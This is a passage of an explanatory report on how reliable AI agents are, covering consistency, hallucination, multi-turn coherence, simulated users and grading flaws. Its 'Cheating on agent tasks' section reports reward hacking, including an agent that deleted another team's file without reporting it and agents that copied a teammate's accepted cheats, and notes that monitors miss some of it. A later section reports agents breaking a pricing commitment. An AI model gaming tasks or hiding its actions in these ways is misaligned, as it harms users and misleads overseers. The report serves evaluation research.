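The temperature settings could bias the results in the opposite direction. The researchers had to run reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, at the provider's default temperature instead of zero. Several of the strongest agents use these models, so the default setting may have made them look less consistent. The bias may be small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero didn't narrow the spread of scores.

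Finally, the 15 models differ in size, training and age, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of capability. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for these differences. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) partly does this by comparing six sizes of one model family, Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often when the question was reworded. Reasoning before answering improved both accuracy and consistency. But answers still changed often, even with reasoning, and the test used single questions instead of agent tasks.

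### Guessing by the models of late 2026

In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton University's tracker were still from April and May. Two other organisations have tested later models, each on one narrow aspect of reliability.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Its test has 3,000 factual questions, which the model can answer or decline, and asks each of them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

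wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%.

On the December 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%.

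The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1% on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can get a very low rate by declining almost everything, so the rate is a poor measure of capability.

The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that developers can reduce guessing separately from increasing what a model knows, which supports Rabanser and colleagues' view that reliability improves most when developers aim for it.

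However, someone reading an answer cares more about how likely it is to be wrong than about the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives results from an older version of the test for Gemini 3 Pro (54% accuracy, 88% hallucination rate) and Claude Opus 4.5 (43% and 58%). Leaving partial answers aside, about 43% of the answers each model gave were wrong. Gemini guessed more readily, but it had fewer questions to guess on. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is about 13%, on a later version of the test without the easiest questions. By this measure, better models have become much more dependable, even if they still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

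The test is of limited use for judging agents. It includes each question only once, so it can't measure consistency. It also tests recall, whereas a refund agent can look up the order. In the airline's work, the nearest equivalent to a question the model can't answer is a customer whose case the policy doesn't cover. A model that tends to guess when it lacks an answer may invent a rule, as Air Canada's chatbot in effect did.

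### Cheating on agent tasks

Gray Swan, a security startup, measures reward hacking, in which an agent appears to complete a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, if the airline told a refund agent to clear all open claims by noon, the agent might close them unresolved.

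These are some of the December 2026 figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
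| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models show that a highly capable agent won't necessarily cheat often, even though it could presumably find more ways to cheat. But this doesn't mean the rates are low because the models are capable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. A developer's efforts to prevent cheating may matter more than the model's capability.

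Cheating is more closely related to compliance than to the other properties of reliability. It also affects tests of those other properties, because a run in which the agent cheats undetected may count as a success. The true rates of cheating may be higher than the published ones. AISI calls its counts of cheating in hacking tests lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases, and other counts probably have the same problem.

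An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often when working with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An airline whose agents share a record of past cases therefore can't rely on scores from agents tested one at a time.

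### Results that would settle the question

Stronger agents usually make fewer mistakes on a given set of tasks, and that alone makes them more consistent. Researchers disagree about whether they are also more reliable than their accuracy would imply. To test this, one could take several sizes of one model, with the same training and scaffold, choose tasks for each size so that all of them are right 80% of the time, and run every task many times. If the larger models were more consistent and better at spotting their own failures, capability would improve reliability beyond reducing mistakes. If they were less consistent, that would support the Princeton researchers' idea that having more ways to solve a task makes results vary. The comparison would need care because the larger models would be working on harder tasks, where any model's results may vary more.

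The airline needs a different experiment, on its own requests. It could test each new model on the same large sample of them and study the mistakes that remain as accuracy rises. Suppose the current agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 90% right, and its confidence scores let staff catch 95% of its 100 mistakes. Five mistakes a day get through. A new agent gets 99% right, but its 10 remaining mistakes have such high confidence scores that staff catch only 20% of them. Eight mistakes a day then get through, so the more accurate agent does more harm unless the airline finds another way to catch its mistakes.

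## Whether agents stay coherent over repeated and long tasks

Most of the tests so far give an agent a short task and check the result. But customers often explain what they want over many messages, and some agents work on one job for hours. Coherence involves three separate questions: whether the agent acts the same way each time it gets the same task, whether it stays consistent with earlier facts and commitments in a conversation, and whether it keeps pursuing the same goal over a long job.

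An agent can be consistent across repeated runs without staying coherent over a long task, and vice versa. A refund agent could take the same steps on every run and still offer a voucher that the customer refused ten messages earlier. Another agent could finish every long task well, using different steps each time.

### Repeated runs of one task

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email there. The ten simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation across the 1,140 runs came from the models.

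Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls with the same edit-distance formula that Rabanser and colleagues use. For the arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, the score at each step was

arguments that both runs share / arguments that appear in either run

If two runs create a calendar event with the same date and title but different lengths, they share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5. The average score was 0.87 for tool choice and 0.69 for arguments. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because runs that call different tools at a step normally score 0 on arguments there too. The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clear ones. The most consistent agent used GPT-4.1-mini, which fits the Princeton finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones.

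Yagubyan concludes that varying the tools predicts failure while varying the arguments is harmless. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when the tool score was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument scores had no significant link with success. But both results are partly due to the grading. A run that leaves out a required tool fails automatically and also lowers the tool score. The grader checked only the key arguments, using loose patterns. Varying the arguments can still do harm, as when the refund agent pays $300 on one run and $900 on the next.

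Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested agents on work where the arguments matter a great deal. They used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which an agent orders tests, medicines and referrals. They gave 50 tasks to two small models, five times each at two temperatures, for 1,000 runs. These are the numbers of tasks in each group:

| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
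|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed an order on at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Agent ordered on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Medical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the grade did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

The medical content of an order can change from run to run without changing the pass-or-fail grade. Some orders also went to an address that the record server rejects, but the benchmark reported them to the agent as successful.

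These agents were poor at the job, however, with average pass rates of 18–31%. In 36 of the 38 tasks where the orders changed between runs but the grade didn't, the agent failed all five runs. In the other two, only the label on an identical procedure code changed. No agent passed every run while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows agents failing in different ways from run to run, which a stronger model might not do.

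The counts in the table also depend on the number of runs, since orders have more chances to differ over more repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of run pairs that disagree, which testers can compare across studies. This share ranged from 8% for Qwen at the lower temperature to 78% for Llama at the higher one.

### Conversations that reveal the task in pieces

Suppose a customer writes, "I need a refund for my trip." Two messages later, the agent learns that the customer has already taken the outbound flight, and then that somebody else paid. If the agent assumed a full refund at the start, it has to drop that assumption.

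In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay coherent over multi-turn conversations by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. Fifteen models tried each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

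Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across several messages. Models still kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in one message, so splitting the text was not the main cause. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction across just two messages was enough to lower scores.

Laban and colleagues split the decline into a loss of ability and a loss of reliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

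The split between aptitude and unreliability is crude because four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail. By the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that solves such a task in nine of its ten conversations has an unreliability of 10. If it solves the task in two to eight of them, its unreliability is 100. Its aptitude is 100 in all these cases. A fall in success from 90% to 60% on every task would therefore appear only as a rise in unreliability. The figures do show that models seldom became completely unable to solve a task, and usually still solved it in some conversations and failed it in others.

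The transcripts suggest this happened because models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on their own early answers. They stayed consistent with what they had written instead of what the user had told them. Restating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it got with complete instructions. Setting the temperature to zero helped little.

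### Later results on newer models

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The newer figure seems to compare instructions split across several messages with the same pieces given in one message. If so, the different baseline could explain about half of the improvement.

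Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison independently in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the failures. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again. Among pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to call software functions and usually hurt when it had to write code, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains useful work.

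Next they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement raised the score. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation got about six attempts and some would have improved by chance. A fairer check compared replacements with plain reruns of the same conversations. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. The model's own words cause some of the failures, but deleting them is not a good general fix.

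The decline also appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports it for questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can search for documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses series of questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be because follow-up questions are harder. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task both in one message and spread over several.

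Other results are more encouraging. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants keep using earlier evidence as a conversation develops, and GPT-5 did so at all three stages for 76 of 100 items. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering raised scores by 7 to 14 points in five model families, although the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested had shown no such advantage. The gain in *Hy-MultiTurn* was smallest on tasks where the model had to hold back from acting, so answering too early may be the hardest part of the problem to fix.

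An airline should therefore not rely on scores from complete requests. It can split its test requests in the same way and count how many fewer refunds the agent gets right.

### How errors compound over a long job

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps is

0.99ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake fails the task, its probability of completing 100 steps is 0.37, and its probability of completing 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. To complete 100 steps nine times in ten, it would have to average no more than about one mistake in 950 steps.

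This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. If the agent can keep recovering, its success rate need not keep falling as the task gets longer. For example, if it goes off track on 1% of steps and, while off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the task lasts.

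A coding agent can recover from a bad edit by running its tests and undoing the change, but a refund agent that has paid the wrong person can recover less easily. The calculation can also overestimate reliability, since one mistake may cause others, as when a model builds on its own wrong answer.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and fit a curve of the model's success rate against those times. From the curve they read the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. These are two of METR's estimates from late 2025:

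| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a 50% success rate, but slightly shorter ones at an 80% success rate. The 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Newer models can do longer tasks than either.

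If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure is 27. A constant risk per minute therefore can't explain the results. The model must have failed some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as one step it couldn't do.

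### A year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each step is easy, but keeping track of stock, prices and deliveries is hard. When Backlund and Petersson introduced the test in 2025, every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when the model ran out of room for earlier text, so limited memory was probably not the main cause.

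According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the benchmark lasts a simulated year and many millions of tokens, and the score is the average over five runs. The average doesn't show how much the runs differ, so a model that earns a lot in two runs and goes bankrupt in three could outscore one with steady results. The score also depends on business skill, so an agent that sticks to a mediocre plan can fall far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would earn.

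In the latest published contest, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, because competition holds down prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This broke a commitment but may have helped it make money, so an agent can do badly on the second question about coherence and well on the third. An airline that measured only profit would give a top score to an agent that promised refunds and then withheld them.

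### Random and systematic failures

An agent may fail because of a random slip that another run would avoid, or because it makes the same mistake every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to measure how much each contributes to failure. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal.

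They use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of results around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the correct refund is $300 and the tester measures error as the average squared distance from it:

| Refunds paid on repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
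|---|---|---|---|
| Always $200 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $200 or $300, equally often | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| $200 or $400, equally often | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-Bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off.

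Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. They also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because harder questions take more reasoning. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate. But telling a model to reason for longer usually lowered error-incoherence slightly, and averaging several answers lowered it more.

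Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so size helped them learn the target more than it helped them reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

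### What the ratio measures on a pass-or-fail task

Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the agent's chance of success. The average result is p and the right result is 1, so

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which on a single pass-or-fail task equals the success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that always fails scores 0. Improving an agent on such a task raises its error-incoherence by definition.

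Over many tasks, the ratio becomes

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This ratio is the chance that an agent would succeed if it reran a task it had just failed. It is 0 for agent A from the start of this report, which always fails the same forty kinds of request, and 0.6 for agent B, which fails at random. Both agents succeed 60% of the time, so the ratio provides information that the average doesn't, though its name is misleading.

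The SWE-Bench measure has the same property. Hägele and colleagues score each repair on its unit tests, small programs that each pass or fail, so the ratio is the chance that a failed unit test would pass on another run. Many unit tests check features that already worked. An agent breaks these features only occasionally, and such failures count almost entirely as variance. An agent that takes more actions has more chances to break something, which could explain the rise in error-incoherence even if the agent doesn't lose track of its goal.

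The multiple-choice measures still depend on the success rate p, though it doesn't fully determine them. With four options, single-letter answers and a squared-error score, the ratio lies between p and (1 + 2p)/3, depending on how the wrong answers are spread. The paper's main measure, which uses logarithms of probabilities, treats nearly all the error on a question as variance if the model answers with single letters and the right answer is its most common one.

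None of this accounts for the main finding. The ratio rose on longer questions, although their lower accuracy would tend to reduce it. On easy questions, larger models had a lower ratio despite their higher accuracy, which would tend to raise it. Faulty answer keys are one possible reason for that lower ratio. A model that gets nearly everything right will still be marked wrong on every run of a question with a wrong key, and those failures count as bias. Hägele and colleagues assume that no such errors exist.

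### The critics' objections

Critics object to the word "incoherence" because people normally call an agent incoherent if it undermines its own aims, but a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The measure is also a ratio, so it does not show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 scores 0.999, though it hardly ever goes wrong. Hägele and colleagues now use the more precise term "error-incoherence" and explain that it describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

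Bias is just as ambiguous. A refund agent that misreads every date in the American format makes a systematic mistake without having a wrong goal. Low bias on quiz questions is therefore weak evidence about whether a much more capable model would pursue its own aims.

A second objection is that comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes differences between questions, such as difficulty, but doesn't rule out every other explanation. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can support any of them. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering. The link between length and variation would still be real, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

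A third objection is that the ratio combines failures with different causes. A refund agent might skip the identity check because the rule came thousands of words earlier and no longer affects its choices. It might never have looked up a warning that it could have found with one tool call. Or it might have all the relevant information and still give the rule too little weight. Any of these failures could happen on some runs and not others, and so count as variance.

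A tester can separate these causes by experiment. If repeating the rule just before the decision fixes the behaviour, the agent had lost track of the rule. If a prompt to look for more information fixes it, the agent had failed to check. Any remaining failures probably come from how the model weighs its rules. I find this objection the most useful of the three for an airline, because each cause needs a different repair.

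### More runs or more varied tasks

A tester needs more runs to find random failures and more varied tasks to find systematic ones. Running many different requests once each can reveal both kinds, whereas repeating a few requests can easily miss the systematic failures.

Repeating a task is most useful after the agent has failed it. An airline could run 1,000 different requests once, then rerun each failed request ten times. If the agent fails 60 requests and 75% of the reruns succeed, error-incoherence is about 0.75.

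The results for each request are more informative than that total. If the agent passes nine of ten reruns on one request, the failure was mostly bad luck, and a second check before payment could catch many similar failures. If it fails all ten, more reruns would add almost no information, so the tester should write variants of the request, with other dates, fares and kinds of ticket, to find out how far the problem extends.

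Long jobs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so testers can start some runs in the middle. They could give the agent a half-finished job containing a mistake, such as a refund recorded against the wrong ticket, and count how often it notices and repairs the mistake before acting on it. This measures recovery directly, which a few complete runs can't do.

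## Whether simulated users, tools and graders match real ones

In most tests of agents, a language model plays the customer, short programs stand in for the company's systems, and a checking program or another model decides whether the agent succeeded. If any of these behaves differently from the real thing, the estimate of the agent's reliability will be wrong, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting it.

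### The same tasks with people and with models

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in τ-bench's online shop. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks with the same agent, typing their own messages.

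A separate experiment on all 115 shop tasks changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulated users between two releases could easily mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

To compare people with simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error. They group tasks by difficulty, take the gap between the two success rates in each group, ignore its direction, and average the gaps, weighted by how many attempts people made. Suppose an airline did this with equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard requests:

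| Requests | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The average success rate is 57% in both columns, which makes the simulation look perfect, but the calibration error is (10 + 20 + 30) / 3, or 20 points.

The error was 15.1 points for American participants. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but it succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

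Simulated users matched some groups of real users less well than others. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, and the calibration error was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the error was 20.3 points. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect may not be the only cause, because the first group was white and the second was Black. But an airline that tested only with simulated customers would not have learned that the agent served one group worse.

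The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵). After that, a second set of runs would probably go better, whether a person or a model played the customer. A simulated rate of zero also can't be an overestimate. Neither point explains why simulation overestimated success on moderate tasks, or why the match with real users differed between dialects.

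### Customers who are too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. 451 people in the United States played the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 models played the same customers.

Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to people, averaged from six parts: writing style, how the user gives information, how they ask for and give clarification, how they react to errors, how they rate the agent afterwards, and calibration of success rates. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

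In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the item and order number, specified how it wanted the refund, and thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs.

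Simulated customers also rarely push back. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a human participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and told the agent to add bags to the booking it had found. An agent tested on such customers is exposed to few who are vague, impatient or annoyed.

The score may understate how useful the models are. Writing style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and it includes details such as how often a user types a dash, which is unlikely to affect a refund. Calibration accounts for only about 4%. GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. So a simulated customer can sound quite unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rates.

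### Whether simulation flatters the agent

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulation puts agents in "easy mode". Their agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time with one of them. This seems to conflict with the finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks.

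The two studies agree better on averages. Over the 18 tasks that Seshadri and colleagues used, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time in simulation and 45.2% with American users, so simulation overstated its success rate by about 5 points. They chose as many very hard tasks as easy ones. The full set of shop tasks has a larger share of easier ones, where simulation can't underestimate success by much, so simulation probably overstates the average for the full set by more. The studies also used different agents, which could explain some of the difference.

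In both studies, the participants were acting from written instructions, which could exaggerate how much simulated users inflate agents' scores. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A participant who misreads the instructions may ask for the wrong keyboard, whereas a real customer knows what they bought. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also introduced a bias the other way by discarding conversations that a model judged to be badly acted, which may have removed some of the confused or careless people that a real airline has to serve.

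### Attempts to build more realistic customers

The easiest fix is to change the simulated user's instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

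When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulated user to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The study used only 18 tasks, so some of these changes are probably noise.

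*RealUserSim*, published in May 2026, bases its simulated users on 7,275 behaviour profiles extracted from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Models acting out these profiles matched real users 45.3% of the time on five aspects of behaviour, up from 24.2%. When they played the users in τ-bench's tasks, agents' success fell by an average of 3.2–3.5%.

Success rates would fall if ordinary simulated users are too easy, but the fall doesn't show that the results moved closer to those with real people. Showing that would require measuring the same agents' success rate with people on the same tasks. If the true gap is close to the 14 points between people and the model that made agents look best, a fall of this size closes only a small part of it. People chatting with a free chatbot may also behave differently from customers seeking refunds.

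A high realism score on one test may not carry over to another. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a model trained to act as a user, which scored 94.0 on *RealUserSim*'s realism test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. A month later, the same model came last of six simulated users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). That comparison used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games.

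Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the realism measures. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early, and checked whether the realism scores fell. Four existing sets of measures caught at most six of the ten, and some gave higher scores to simulated users told to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but the researchers had designed them with these faults in mind.

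Simulated users accepted poor work even without such instructions. In one session, a simulated customer wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The customer called both results "perfect". A simulated airline customer might likewise thank an agent that only explains how to claim a refund as warmly as one that issues the refund.

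### Simulated tools

There is less evidence about simulated tools. *When Simulation Lies* describes a benchmark with 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure. In one, a badly set timeout leaves the agent waiting forever. In another, two servers offer tools with the same name, which can freeze the software that connects them to the agent. Taking faults from documented failures is better than inventing them, but a bug report doesn't show how often a fault happens.

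An airline can check its simulated tools far more easily than its simulated customers. It can send the same thousand order lookups to the real system and the simulated one, then compare error rates, response times and each field of the replies. Payments are harder to check this way because real ones move money, but most payment companies offer a test version of their service.

### Errors in the answer key

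Even with perfect simulated customers and tools, a test can misgrade agents if its expected answers are wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, which led Rabanser and colleagues to drop 24 of the tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a separate audit, made before they learned of the first, that found 25 flawed tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

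Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks on all five runs. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they may have missed tasks where the answer key accepts a wrong answer.

Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent was more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Among the reliability measures, predictability improved most, mainly because the agents' stated confidence was better calibrated. For example, an agent might handle 90 of 100 requests correctly and report 90% confidence each time. If the answer key wrongly marks 20 of those 90 as failures, the measured success rate is 70%, and the agent appears overconfident by 20 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. Training it to be less confident would then make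 its calibration worse.

Consistency did not reliably improve on the sound tasks, which makes sense, because a wrong key can make an agent look consistent.

### End-state checks and customers' opinions

An end-state check can also fail a good run when the answer key lists only one of several acceptable outcomes. If a morning flight and an afternoon flight suit the customer equally well but the key lists only the morning one, an agent that books the afternoon one fails. *CRAB-Bench* deals with this by accepting any solution that meets a defined set of conditions.

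Graders can also pass bad runs. *Veritas* (2026) tests end-state checks by giving them near-misses, slightly altered versions of the correct actions. On some τ²-bench tasks, the check caught an average of only 53% of these near-misses. On 24 airline tasks, the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so the check would also pass an agent that did nothing or crashed at the first message.

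People who did the tasks often disagreed with τ-bench's check on whether the agent had succeeded. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and they judged 33% of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what users care about.

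Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They had three people rate 150 simulated conversations without knowing the outcome. Of the 40 the panel rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed the check, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. They treat the check as correct and conclude that satisfaction is unrelated to success.

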